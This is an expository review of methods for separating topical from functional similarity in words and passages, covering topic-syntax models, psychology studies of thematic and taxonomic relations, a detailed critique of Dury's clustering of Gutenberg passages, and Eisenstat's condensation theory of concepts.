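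Functional similarity isn't better for every purpose. MacAvaney and Zeldes found that grammatical embeddings were on average slightly better at sorting questions by type and slightly worse at recognising names. Levy and Goldberg report that their grammatical embeddings did "dramatically worse" than window-based ones on some standard analogy tasks. Turney's ten-option test also showed that functional similarity isn't enough for analogies when the wrong answers mix up the subjects, though Turney's SAT results may seem to suggest otherwise.

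### Short-range order and long-range content

These methods use taggers and parsers trained on sentences that people have labelled. *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, by Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, separates the two kinds of information without annotated grammar. Like temporal SAEs, it relies on the fact that grammar works within a sentence, while content persists throughout a document.

Their composite model has two parts. A hidden Markov model handles short-range order. It assumes that every word belongs to an unobserved class, and that each word's class depends on the class of the word before it. The other part is a topic model like LDA, which handles long-range content. The recipe for writing a document is:

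1. Draw the document's topic proportions, as in LDA.
2. For each word, draw a class, given the class of the previous word.
3. If it is the one class reserved for content, draw a topic from the proportions and then a word from that topic.
4. If it is any other class, draw a word from that class's own distribution, which is the same for all documents.

If the previous word had class $c'$ and $s$ is the content class, the next word is $w$ with probability

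$$p(w \mid c', \theta) = \sum_{c \neq s} \pi(c \mid c')\, \phi_{c,w} \;+\; \pi(s \mid c') \sum_k \theta_k\, \beta_{k,w}$$

where $\pi(c \mid c')$ is the probability that class $c$ follows class $c'$, and $\phi_{c,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in class $c$. The last sum is the formula for LDA. In the earlier example of a document that was 70% sea and 30% family, it gave "captain" a probability of 0.0143. If content words follow "the" 70% of the time, and "captain" occurs in no other class, then the probability that "captain" comes next after "the" is 0.7 × 0.0143, or about 0.01. After a word that content words seldom follow, it would be much lower.

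Griffiths and colleagues compare this to the game Mad Libs, in which players fill the gaps in a template with words from a list. On a mixed collection of about 38,000 documents, LDA alone filled its topics with "the", "of" and commas. The composite model put those into classes, leaving topics such as "blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs". Its classes included prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs, though it was given no grammatical categories.

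The result was different for 1,713 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, where "model", "algorithm" and "network" were grouped with the syntax rather than the topics. In a general encyclopedia, "algorithm" would be a strong sign of what an article is about, but it hardly distinguishes one machine-learning paper from another. In these papers, the word is easier to predict from its position in a sentence, for example after "in this" or "the proposed", than from the paper's topic. The topics contained words whose use varies between papers, such as "synaptic" and "dendritic".

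A word can also count as content in one sentence and not in another within the same corpus. "Control" is an ordinary verb in a sentence about what network activity can control, but content in a sentence about adaptive control systems. "Graph" may mean a figure in one paper and a mathematical object in another. The model uses the rest of the document to estimate whether each occurrence of a word is content.

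The boundary between topic and syntax therefore depends on the corpus. In a library of only sea stories, "captain" and "deck" would probably end up in the syntactic classes for the same reason "algorithm" did, although every story would still be about the sea. These classes aren't purely grammatical either. One had "model", "algorithm", "system", "problem" and "method" near the top of its list. These are all nouns, but they also name things that a machine-learning paper presents or solves. The model seems to have learned this functional similarity from word order.

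### Thematic, taxonomic and relational links

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between thematic and taxonomic relations. Cow and grass are thematically related because they play different parts in the same events, while cow and sheep are taxonomically related because they are the same kind of thing and share many properties. Topical similarity corresponds fairly well to thematic relations, and many of the functional neighbours that Levy and Goldberg found are taxonomic.

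Betz and Coley (2020), in *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology*, review evidence against the older view in developmental psychology that young children group things thematically and switch to taxonomic groups as they grow up. Even two-year-olds use kinds to infer hidden properties, and adults often pair a sheep with wool rather than with a goat. In their own studies of 452 children in New England, the children sorted pictures of plants and animals by kind much more readily than by shared habitat. Older children and those from more rural places were better at sorting both ways.

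Betz and Coley conclude that people switch between the two kinds of similarity depending on what they want to know. An animal's insides are likely to resemble those of its relatives, but it is likely to catch diseases from its neighbours. Commercial fishermen, for example, generalise an unfamiliar property to fish of the same kind, and a disease to ecologically linked fish. Both kinds of group recur in new contexts and support predictions about new cases, though about different things, so both can be concepts in the working sense.

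Neither relation adequately describes what psychologists call relational categories. A fence, a river and poverty can all be barriers, although all they have in common is that they block something. You can recognise a tulip by looking at it, but you can't tell whether a man is a guest without knowing whose house he is in. Membership can also be temporary, since the man stops being a guest when he goes home.

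Carpenter and mason don't show which type of similarity is involved, because they belong to the same kind (craftsmen) and also play the same role towards their materials. A better example, which Turney takes from the SAT, is that traffic is to a street as water is to a riverbed. Traffic and water both flow along something that carries them, but they are hardly the same kind of thing. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds, the most specific category that contains both is "entity". Turney still got the right answer to this question using his function space.

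### How people learn the two kinds of link

Children could in principle learn both kinds of link from the words they hear. "Juicy" and "apple" often occur together, which is direct co-occurrence. "Apple" and "pear" may seldom occur together, but both occur with "juicy", which is shared co-occurrence. In *Experience and maturation*, Savic, Unger and Sloutsky (2023) tested whether people form links from such patterns alone.

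Thirty-two four-year-olds and 28 adults heard stories that paired a made-up adjective with a familiar noun and with a made-up one, as in "foobly apple" and "foobly mipp". A second set paired "dodish" with "horse" and "geck". The sentences gave no other clue to what the new words meant, and "apple" and "mipp" never occurred together. The participants then completed sentences such as "Jimmy saw a foobly …", which tested direct links between words that had occurred together. They also had to call pictures of apples, horses, and other fruits and mammals either "mipp" or "geck", which tested shared links between nouns paired with the same adjective.

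Both age groups learned direct links, with scores of 0.19 for the children and 0.47 for the adults on a scale where 0 means guessing. Only the adults showed clear evidence of shared links. In the picture test, 22 of 23 adults did better than chance, compared with 5 of 32 children. The researchers excluded five adults who scored far below chance, but including them doesn't change the conclusion. Most of the pictures showed fruits and mammals that the stories hadn't mentioned, so the adults also extended the new words to other members of each category.

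One possible explanation was that the children's direct links were too weak to build on, so the researchers tripled the training for a new group of four-year-olds. Their direct links reached 0.53, slightly above those of the adults in the first experiment. Strong direct links don't seem to be enough, though, since only 27% of these children did better than chance on the pictures, compared with 81% of the new adults.

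In *Building Interconnected Networks of Word Knowledge Over Time*, the same researchers, Unger, Savic and Sloutsky, later ran three sessions on separate days with children aged four, five and six. The four-year-olds did not improve from one session to the next, but the five- and six-year-olds improved on both kinds of link. In a picture test that covered both kinds, the six-year-olds improved only on shared links, probably because their direct links were already very strong in the first session. Age predicted the strength of shared links even after the researchers accounted for the number of sessions and how well the children had learned the direct links. The researchers suggest that the ability to combine separate experiences has to develop.

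*No frills* (Unger, 2023) found that simple regularities in language that young children are able to learn can contribute to their knowledge of word meanings. But the findings above suggest that people learn which words occur together more easily than they take the further step of learning which words occur in the same places.

An embedding compares words by their contexts, so it measures both topical and functional similarity by shared co-occurrence, rather than by whether the two words occur together. "Carpenter" and "wood" matched perfectly when the contexts were documents, and they still shared the neighbour "cut" when the contexts were words. In the experiments, "apple" and "mipp" shared a neighbour and both came right after the adjective, so the results can't show whether the adults would have linked two words that shared a neighbour but had different positions in the sentence.

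### Whether "functional" means one thing

Researchers have used the term for at least three kinds of likeness between words:

- Grammatical form. With grammatical contexts, the five nearest neighbours of "dancing" were all words ending in "-ing", such as "singing", "rapping" and "busking". The neighbours of "Turing" were scientists whose surnames end in "-ing", which Levy and Goldberg think may be due to errors by the part-of-speech tagger.
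- Kind. Florida and Texas are both states, and a table and a bed are both furniture.
- Role. Traffic and water both flow along something, and a river and poverty can both get in somebody's way.

Two words can have the same form, name the same kind of thing, or name things with the same role, but these similarities don't always occur together. "Singing" and "rusting" have the same form but name different kinds of event. A guest and a host are both people but have opposite roles. A river and poverty are different kinds of thing but can have the same role.

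The grammatical embeddings seem to depend mainly on a word's form and kind. Levy and Goldberg looked up which contexts each word activated most strongly. For "Batman" these were "and Superman" and "and Spider-Man", and for "dancing" they included "and singing". Subjects and objects of verbs did not appear at the top of the lists, although they made "carpenter" match "mason" in the two-sentence corpus. People usually join words of the same form and kind with "and", so an embedding that learns from such pairs needn't represent who does what to whom.

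The ranking tests can't show whether an embedding captures roles. The psychologists' similar pairs include hair and fur, and house and cabin, so a method can do well by recognising kinds. The SAT questions are better evidence. Turney's function space alone answered 50.8% of them correctly, while the best earlier method based on WordNet's hierarchy of kinds answered 43.0% correctly. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if function space captured some roles that a hierarchy of kinds misses.

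Some psychologists use "functional" for almost the opposite of what Turney means. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to thematic links, such as the one between Boeing and a suitcase, because the two things complement each other in use. In the experiment, 19 students saw a brand name followed by a product. After "Boeing", both "suitcase" and "helicopter" were easier to recognise as words than an unrelated product like "shirt". But only the thematic products, such as "suitcase", reduced the N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is harder to fit with what came before.

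The experiment is small, but it is some evidence that people process the two relations differently. It also shows that the relations are hard to separate. The researchers chose products to represent one relation or the other, but raters gave the thematic products 4.1 out of 7 for belonging to the same category or having the same features, compared with 5.0 for the taxonomic ones.

A passage is a farewell because one character is leaving another, whoever and wherever they are. In this respect, "farewell" is more like "barrier" or "guest" than like "Texas". A method that rates "table" and "bed" as more similar than "cradle" and "baby" can recognise kinds of things, but it might still fail to group a goodbye at a ship's rail with one in the hall of a country house.

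## Functional categories of passages found from what occurs near what

A passage's surroundings may show what it does in a text even when its words don't. Farewells, for example, tend to come before journeys, and quarrels before apologies or fights. In March 2026 Dury applied this idea to 9,766 books and reported groups of passages that share a function rather than a subject. Researchers had previously looked for such categories by hand in folktales and by algorithm in news reports.

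### Plot functions and the order of news reports

In 1928 the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp listed 31 functions that recur across Russian fairy tales, including a prohibition, its violation and the hero's departure. A function is a character's act together with its significance for the plot. A hero who marries a princess and a father who marries a widow with two daughters perform the same act, but the functions differ because the first marriage ends the troubles and the second starts them. Propp found the functions by reading, and held that the ones present in a tale always come in the same order.

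Barzilay and Lee (2004), in *Catching the Drift*, learned a simpler kind of order from unlabelled news reports. Their content model is a hidden Markov model whose unobserved states produce whole sentences. To build one for a single domain, such as earthquakes, the algorithm:

1. clusters the sentences of all the articles by the word pairs they contain, and treats each cluster as a state;
2. estimates how likely one state is to follow another from how often a sentence of the first kind comes immediately before one of the second;
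3. finds the most probable sequence of states for each article, and moves each sentence to the cluster that matches its state;
4. repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

The third step can move a sentence to a different cluster based on the sentences around it. "The temblor injured dozens" probably describes the new earthquake if it comes early in a report. At the end, where Reuters often mentions previous earthquakes, the same sentence probably describes an old one. Barzilay and Lee call the states topics, but "previous earthquakes, mentioned at the end" is partly a role. Summaries built with these models matched human-written ones 88% of the time, compared with 69% for taking the first few sentences. But the method relies on articles that follow a formula, and novels vary much more.

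### Dury's method

Dury takes books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and processes them in five steps:

1. Cut each book into passages of 50 tokens, each overlapping the one before by 15 tokens. This gives 24,964,565 passages.
2. Turn each passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers with an existing embedding model, BGE-large-en-v1.5.
3. Pair each passage with every passage up to 15 places away in the same book, which gives 373,296,555 pairs.
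4. Train a network $f$ to bring the two vectors of each pair together.
5. Run k-means on the network's outputs with k set to 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

The network has 29.4 million parameters and computes

$$f(x) = \text{normalise}\big(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original embedding, $g$ is a stack of ordinary network layers, and normalising sets the length of the result to 1. The number $\alpha$ ended up at 0.756 after training, so the network adjusts the original embedding and doesn't replace it. For a batch of $B = 512$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, training lowers the loss

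$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right], \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(y_j)}{0.05}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true partner of $x_i$ among 512 candidates, and the second is the corresponding probability for the true partner of $y_i$. The other 511 candidates come from the other pairs in the batch. After 150 passes through the data, the model ranked the true partner first 42.75% of the time, while random guessing would do so 0.2% of the time.

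Dury expects this to group passages by transition structure, meaning the kinds of passage that come before and after them. The specific passages around a departure differ between a Jane Austen novel and a Western, but in both, a departure tends to follow rising tension and come before a journey. If the network learns this, it should place the two departures close together even if they share no vocabulary.

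### What the training rewards

The number of pairs shows that the training data contain no order. A book with $n$ passages has $n-1$ pairs that are one place apart, $n-2$ pairs that are two places apart, and so on up to 15, for a total of $15n - 120$. Over all the books this comes to

$$24{,}964{,}565 \times 15 - 9{,}766 \times 120 = 373{,}296{,}555$$

which is exactly the number reported. Each pair therefore counts once, whichever passage comes first. The loss doesn't bring the order back, because both passages go through the same network, as Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, explains for an earlier system with the same objective. If we reversed the order of the passages in every book, the training pairs would be the same. The model can learn that farewells and journeys occur near each other, but not which comes first.

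So it's misleading for Dury to say that the concepts emerge from "the statistics of what-follows-what". The paper that introduced the approach was clearer about this. Dury (2026), in *Predictive Associative Memory*, contrasts undirected association with the successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning that does have a direction:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s'] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

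This is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ when starting from $s$, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If farewells usually precede journeys, $M$ is higher from farewell to journey than from journey to farewell. In *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, Schilling, Kinfe and Krauss (2026) trained networks to predict which words tend to follow a given word over several distances, and they report that word classes emerge. Nobody seems to have tried the same with passages from novels.

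A second problem is that the network receives one passage at a time. According to Eridos' *What does text do?*, a plain-language account by Dury, the model compares what tends to come before and after each passage. But these neighbours only affect training, from which the network learns, at best, what usually surrounds passages of a given kind. Afterwards, a passage's cluster depends entirely on the embedding of its own 50 tokens. Dury gives the example of a moonlit face at a window, which may be romantic in one novel and frightening in another. If the two descriptions have the same embedding, they always go in the same cluster, whatever surrounds them. The method would also put both uses of "The temblor injured dozens" in one cluster, which Barzilay and Lee's method needn't do.

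What it learns about those surroundings depends on what the loss rewards. The ideal score for two passages is, up to a constant, the same one that Turney used for words and contexts: the logarithm of how often they form a pair relative to chance. Some invented but fairly plausible numbers show what that means for settings and acts:

| A passage with this property | Has neighbours with this property | Share of those neighbours | Share of all passages | Log of the ratio |
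|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ship | On a ship | 95% | 2% | 3.9 |
| In a house | In a house | 95% | 40% | 0.9 |
| Farewell | Farewell | 20% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Farewell | Journey | 30% | 3% | 2.3 |

A rare setting that lasts for many pages gets a high score, so the training should draw ship passages together at least as strongly as farewells. A common setting gets a low score, so the act could matter more among passages set in houses, which would help explain why some of the clusters look functional. The last row fits Dury's interpretation less well, because the training also draws farewells towards journeys. Farewells and journeys have different functions in a story, but the training makes them alike because they occur near each other.

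The 511 wrong candidates come mostly from other books. For a pair from a book of average length, about 2,556 passages, a random batch contains on average 0.05 wrong candidates from the same book. A model that could only recognise which book a passage came from would therefore be able to find the right candidate 95% of the time. For a book as long as *War and Peace*, with 20,962 passages, the figure is 65%. Both are well above the 42.75% that the trained model achieved. Fifty tokens seldom identify a book, but the period, the author's style, the characters' names or the language can help narrow it down. Also, 6.7% of the pairs are adjacent passages, which share 15 tokens of text.

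There is a precedent for this problem. An early language model called BERT learned partly by judging whether the second of two segments really followed the first or came from another document. *ALBERT* (2019) compares this with a task in which the wrong answer is the same two segments in reverse order:

| Extra training task | Accuracy at spotting a segment from another document | Accuracy at spotting reversed order |
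|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Segment from another document | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Reversed order | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The model trained with wrong candidates from other documents did no better than guessing at order, even though its examples contained the order. *ALBERT* concludes that the model had learned only to detect a change of topic. The result may not carry over completely to Dury's network, which is a different kind of model and uses a wider window, but it suggests that a model will use subject matter if that is enough for the training task. Taking the wrong candidates from distant parts of the same book would make recognising authors and periods much less useful.

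### Whether limited capacity produces concepts

Dury's explanation for why the method finds concepts is that the network is too small for its task:

1. The network has to learn 373 million pairs with 29.4 million parameters.
2. It can't memorise them all, as the 42.75% accuracy shows.
3. It can still do better than guessing by learning patterns that recur in many books.
4. These patterns are the concepts, and they also apply to new books because they don't depend on any particular one.

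By contrast, the earlier system in *Association ≠ Similarity* learned to connect pairs of encyclopedia passages that people need together to answer a question. One passage might say who directed *Pulp Fiction* and the other where Quentin Tarantino was born. A network with 4.2 million parameters reached 97% accuracy on 20,742 such pairs. Using these pairs raised the share of needed passages that appeared in the top five search results from 83.1% to 91.6%. But when Dury trained on one set of questions and tested on another, the share stayed at 83.2%. On a harder set of questions, it fell by 7.6 points.

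Memorising the books looks infeasible, because the network has only slightly more than one parameter for each of the 25 million passages. Counting pairs instead would overstate the task, since the order of the passages determines all the pairs. By comparison, the question-answering network had about 200 parameters per pair.

The two experiments differ in much more than capacity. One used thousands of pairs and the other hundreds of millions, and models usually generalise better from more data. The pairing of encyclopedia passages depends on the questions someone happened to write, whereas neighbouring passages in a novel nearly always have something in common. The networks also differ. Dury describes both as having four layers of width 1,024, which would give 4,204,545 parameters. That is the exact count for the question-answering system, but the network for the books has 29,404,161, which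 fits eight layers with an inner width of 2,048.

An accuracy of 42.75% also doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from limited capacity. Fifty tokens often don't reveal what happens on the next page, so even a model that had learned every general pattern would often choose wrongly. One could check by measuring accuracy on pairs from unseen books, since the further it fell below 42.75%, the more the network would have memorised, but Dury reports only the training accuracy. A pilot on 2,000 novels reached 51.0% after 100 passes, as one would expect if capacity matters, but it used different books and less training. Dury concedes that nobody has varied the accuracy systematically, for example by training networks of several sizes on the same pairs.

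The fourth step has a bigger gap. Limited capacity may explain why a network learns general patterns instead of individual links, but subject matter, period and style are general patterns too. A small network trained on these pairs should keep whatever best predicts nearness, and nothing in the argument shows that function does.

### What the clusters contain

At k = 100, the clusters contain about 250,000 passages each, and a language model read samples to name them. "Direct confrontation and negotiation" has 460,753 passages from 5,088 books, including diplomatic talks, drawing-room arguments and interrogations. "Cynical worldly wisdom" contains shrewd remarks about human nature from satires, novels and essays. A cluster about detective investigation includes the passage in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* where Mr Utterson begins asking about a mysterious door, although the passage has no detective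 vocabulary. The scenes of horror in the rainforest and the country house come from a cluster at k = 250 that Dury calls "discovery of death or horror".

K-means on the plain embeddings instead gave clusters for money, fear, ships and religion. One called "emotional despair" included passages by Mary Shelley, Alexandre Dumas and Nathaniel Hawthorne. These examples suggest a difference between the two methods, since confrontations occur in many settings and have no obvious subject in common.

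Other clusters follow subject matter. The clusters at k = 1,000 include one for cats and one for witchcraft and folk magic, and those at k = 2,000 include one for the Franco-Prussian War. One of the 100 broader clusters consists of passages in German. A cluster of deathbed scenes spans adventure stories, devotional writing and satire, but its passages have doctors, patients and medical vocabulary in common, so a topic model might well find it too.

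Dury replies that the passages in such cases share a treatment as well as a topic. The cat cluster is "affectionate, observational, and slightly anthropomorphising", and zoological descriptions of cats should go elsewhere. Dury also expects a sardonic remark about cats to join a sardonic remark about dogs. This is a good prediction because it separates treatment from subject, but the paper doesn't test it. The cat cluster seems to count against it, since Dury describes its passages as about cats and "not animals generally". If affection held the cluster together, it should also include fond passages about dogs.

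Dury's categories are narrative functions, registers (styles of speech or writing), literary traditions, scene templates and conventions for particular subjects. The list is so broad that it's hard to say what kind of cluster would count against the claim. A register such as sailor dialect recurs across books and supports predictions, so it can be a concept in the working sense, but that doesn't make it a function in Propp's sense.

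The names are also weak evidence. Dury calls them interpretive aids, not outputs of the method. In the online demonstration, a language model explains why a passage belongs to its cluster. Eridos publishes the prompt, which states that the clusters reflect structure and that a label that seems wrong is often "the most interesting case", where the model should look for a structural parallel. With these instructions, the model will probably find a parallel for almost any passage, including one in the wrong cluster.

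### Comparisons with other clusterings

Dury compared the trained network with plain embeddings, with an untrained network, and with simple averaging, which replaces each embedding by the mean of all those up to 15 places away in the same book. All the clusterings here have k = 100:

| Vectors | Books in corpus | Mean books per cluster | As a share of the corpus | Mean share of a cluster from its largest book | Mean cosine within clusters |
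|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embeddings | 2,000 | 1,905 | 95% | 2.3% | 0.493 |
| Trained network | 2,000 | 1,121 | 56% | 7.9% | 0.454 |
| Averaged embeddings | 2,000 | 726 | 36% | 8.1% | 0.861 |
| Trained network | 9,766 | 4,508 | 46% | 4.0% | 0.378 |
| Untrained network | 9,766 | 8,553 | 88% | 1.1% | 0.473 |

On the same 2,000 books, the trained clusters were narrower than the plain ones. Dury concedes this and says many followed particular authors and traditions. With 9,766 books, according to Dury, "the pattern reverses" because 4,508 is more than 1,905. But no cluster can contain more than 2,000 books when the corpus has only 2,000. As a share of the corpus, the trained clusters covered less after the increase, 46% instead of 56%. The larger corpus has shorter and more varied books, which may explain some of the drop, so the drop doesn't show that the clusters became narrower in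 any important sense. But it does remove the main evidence that heavier compression made them broader.

The number of books that clusters cover isn't a good measure of concepts. Dury takes wide coverage to show that the trained clusters are patterns across authors, but takes the untrained network's even wider coverage to show that its clusters have no meaningful structure. The plain embeddings' clusters cover 95% of the books, yet they are about recognisable subjects. The untrained network may well give much the same clusters, since its formula also keeps part of the original embedding.

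The averages for the finest clusterings also leave out some clusters. Dury set a minimum number of books per cluster, and at k = 2,000 only 980 of the 2,000 clusters met it.

Averaging is the most informative baseline because it uses the same neighbours as the training. Two adjacent averages share nearly all their passages, so long stretches of a book fall into the same cluster. Dury argues that the trained network does something different, because its clusters draw on more books and the passages within them are less similar. The numbers partly support this, but the trained clusters are closer to the averaged ones than to the plain ones in the number of books and in the share from the largest book. The cosines are hard to compare because each row uses a different space. To find out whether the trained clusters combine passages with different meanings, one would have to measure the cosines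 of the plain embeddings within them.

For the shuffling control, Dury put the passages of each book in the pilot corpus in random order and trained the network again. Cross-boundary recall fell by 95.2%. Dury introduced this measure for a simulated world of 20 rooms, where it is the fraction of states experienced close together, but in different rooms, that the model retrieves. The drop is good evidence that the original network had learned something about which passages are close together within a book. It isn't evidence about function, because subject matter also changes from page to page, and shuffling destroys the patterns of both. Clusters from the shuffled network would be more useful, but the paper reports only the recall. Shuffling within books keeps the author, period and style of every pair, so any cluster that survived would probably depend on those.

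Further checks found that few clusters depended on unusual passage lengths, and that in 10 of the 100, more than a tenth of the passages came from one book. None was concentrated near the beginning or end of books, which Dury counts in the clusters' favour because it means they aren't just openings and endings. But Propp's functions have typical places in a tale, with the hero's departure early and the wedding last. Long novels contain many departures, so clusters without a typical place could still be functions like Propp's, but they look more like modes of writing that can occur anywhere.

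### Five unseen novels

The final evidence comes from five novels that weren't in the training data. The network transformed their passages, and Dury assigned each one to the nearest existing cluster centre. The comparison used centres from plain embeddings of the 2,000-book corpus.

| Novel | Passages | Clusters used, trained | Clusters used, plain | Share in top five clusters, trained | Share in top five clusters, plain |
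|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 1,057 | 51 | 87 | 77.6% | 32.2% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 4,697 | 80 | 89 | 66.5% | 25.2% |
| *Frankenstein* | 2,638 | 83 | 96 | 60.6% | 42.4% |
| *The War of the Worlds* | 2,157 | 86 | 86 | 52.6% | 36.7% |
| *Dracula* | 5,879 | 98 | 100 | 39.1% | 19.5% |

In all five novels, the trained clusters were more concentrated. Dury takes this as a sign that each novel has a limited repertoire of structural modes and that the concepts transfer to new books. *Dracula*, with its diaries, letters and newspaper cuttings, has the widest repertoire.

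But the training draws neighbouring passages together, so it should concentrate a novel in fewer clusters whatever those clusters mean. A network that had learned only to recognise an author's style would put all of *Alice* into one cluster and get a perfect score. Averaged embeddings would probably concentrate the novels strongly too, since they change slowly from one passage to the next, but Dury doesn't report that baseline for the novels. Being able to assign the passages to clusters doesn't show transfer either, because k-means has a nearest centre for every vector, whatever text it came from.

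A network that smooths over nearby passages and recognises a book's style would also explain much of what Dury says about individual scenes. For example, in *Dracula*, the trained clusters stay the same as the travel journal moves from mountains to villages to food, while the plain ones keep changing. In *Alice*, the Mad Hatter's tea party and the Queen's croquet game share a cluster.

The changes are harder to explain this way. The trained assignment in *Dracula* shifts when the journal turns from travel to dread, although the text is still describing a castle. "Solitary journey with introspection" accounts for 21.9% of *Frankenstein* and 24.1% of *The War of the Worlds*, but only 0.8% of *Alice*. These percentages seem to fit the novels, so the clusters do pick up something that carries over to new books. It may be a simple feature, though. *Frankenstein* and *The War of the Worlds* have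 first-person narrators and *Alice* doesn't, so a cluster that mainly responded to "I" in narration could produce similar numbers.

Dury acknowledges many of these limits. The results come from one training run per corpus, Dury tested the plain embeddings and the shuffling control only on the smaller corpus, and nobody has asked people to judge the clusters. Dury also didn't vary passage length or test whether the clusters help with any practical task. There seems to be no independent follow-up so far.

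### A test with two labels

People could settle most of this by labelling the same passages twice, once for subject and once for function. The sample would need to include every combination of subject and function, as the four passages on a ship and in a country house do. With 10 subjects, 10 functions and 20 passages for each combination, it would have 2,000 passages, all from books outside the training data. One group of readers would label the subjects and another the functions, without seeing the clusters or their names. The second group would need to read the surrounding pages, because Propp's two marriages look alike without them. If these readers often disagreed about functions, the labels would be too unreliable to test any method.

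Each clustering then gets three numbers, based on pairs of passages by different authors:

- $F$, the probability that two passages with the same function but different subjects are in the same cluster;
- $S$, the probability for two passages with the same subject but different functions;
- $B$, the probability for two passages that differ in both.

Subtracting $B$ corrects for clusterings that put many passages together regardless of content. For the four passages, the possible groupings into pairs give these scores:

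| Grouping | $F - B$ | $S - B$ |
|---|---|---|
| By setting | 0 | 1 |
| By act | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonals | −1 | −1 |

The full sample has 180,000 pairs of each of the first and second kinds, before excluding pairs by the same author, so even small differences should be measurable. The plain, averaged, shuffled, untrained and trained versions should all use the same books and the same k. If Dury is right, the trained clusters will have a higher $F - B$ than every other version and a lower $S - B$ than the plain one. If both scores rise, the training has made the clusters better in general without moving them from subject to function. If the averaged embeddings do equally well, the learned network is unnecessary.

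Register needs its own label, separate from function. Confrontations usually contain dialogue, so a cluster of heated dialogue would score well for function even if it didn't separate threats from proposals. Comparing only dialogue passages with one another would show whether the clusters still track function. Training a version that distinguishes what comes before a passage from what comes after it would also be worthwhile, since any gain over the present version would have to come from order.

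Stories with a known order offer an easier first check. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025) uses narratives from 1,100 people who either retold Cinderella or described a daily routine. In a plain embedding, "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a cosine of about 0.75, though they belong to different points in the story. The ballgown sentence and "A carriage made of food" belong to adjacent events but had a cosine of only about 0.25. The researchers then trained classifiers to assign each statement to one of 8 events in Cinderella or 11 in the routine. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, and moves from one event to the next were much more common than moves back.

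When Nour and colleagues applied the Cinderella classifiers to the daily routines and to 10,000 stories written by language models, the events still tended to come out in forward order. A plain embedding therefore contains some information about a statement's place in a sequence that doesn't depend on the subject, though some of this may only be whether the statement sounds like a beginning or an end. The classifiers needed event labels, so this isn't unsupervised discovery, but it means that a network like Dury's could in principle find functions in the embeddings it starts from.

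## Concepts as shared information with a scope

Most of the methods so far choose between grouping passages by setting and by act, or trade one off against the other. In the 2025 paper "Condensation: a theory of concepts", Sam Eisenstat asks instead where to store each piece of information. Every piece has a scope, the set of observations it is about. "This chapter takes place at sea" is about all the passages in the chapter, while "the mate throws down the chart" is about only one.

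### Storing information for cheap answers

Demski (2025), in a review called *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, saves text whenever a visitor asks about both, because the clerk fetches one copy of the equations instead of a copy in each subject's notebook.

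The observations are random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$. A filing has one latent variable $Y_S$ for each non-empty set $S$ of observations, and $S$ is the scope of $Y_S$. Most of these latents are usually empty. The only rule is that the latents with $X_i$ in their scope must together determine $X_i$, so that no information is lost.

The theory measures information by entropy. The entropy of a variable, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is roughly the average number of bits it takes to record its value. To answer a question about a set $A$ of observations, we read every latent whose scope overlaps $A$, at a cost of

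$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H\big(Y_S \mid Y_T \text{ for all } T \supsetneq S\big)$$

The condition after the bar means that, for each latent, we count only the bits still unknown after reading the latents with strictly wider scopes. We have to read those latents anyway, because their scopes also overlap $A$.

The score can't be lower than $H(X_A)$, the information in the answer itself. If $R_A$ stands for everything we read, the excess splits into two parts:

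$$\text{score}(A) - H(X_A) = \underbrace{\text{score}(A) - H(R_A)}_{\text{repetition}} + \underbrace{H(R_A \mid X_A)}_{\text{irrelevance}}$$

Repetition is the amount of information we read again after already reading it, and irrelevance is the amount we read that isn't part of the answer. A filing is perfect if both are zero for every possible question.

Eisenstat uses "concept" for a latent together with its scope, even if the scope is a single observation. This is broader than the working sense of "concept" as a pattern that recurs across contexts, which needs a scope of at least two observations.

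### A topic and three words

Suppose a fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens is then "cat" or "dog" with equal probability if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability if it is tools. The three tokens together contain 4 bits of information, 1 for the topic and 1 for each choice between two words. A single token contains 2 bits, because it is equally likely to be any of the four words. Two tokens together contain 3 bits rather than 4, because they share a topic.

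| Cost in bits of a question about | One token | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each token stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic filed under all three tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If we store each token whole, we have to read the topic twice to answer a question about tokens 1 and 2. The single file is as short as possible, which is what ordinary compression aims for, but we have to read 2 irrelevant bits to answer a question about one token. If we file the topic under all three tokens, we read the fewest possible bits for every question.

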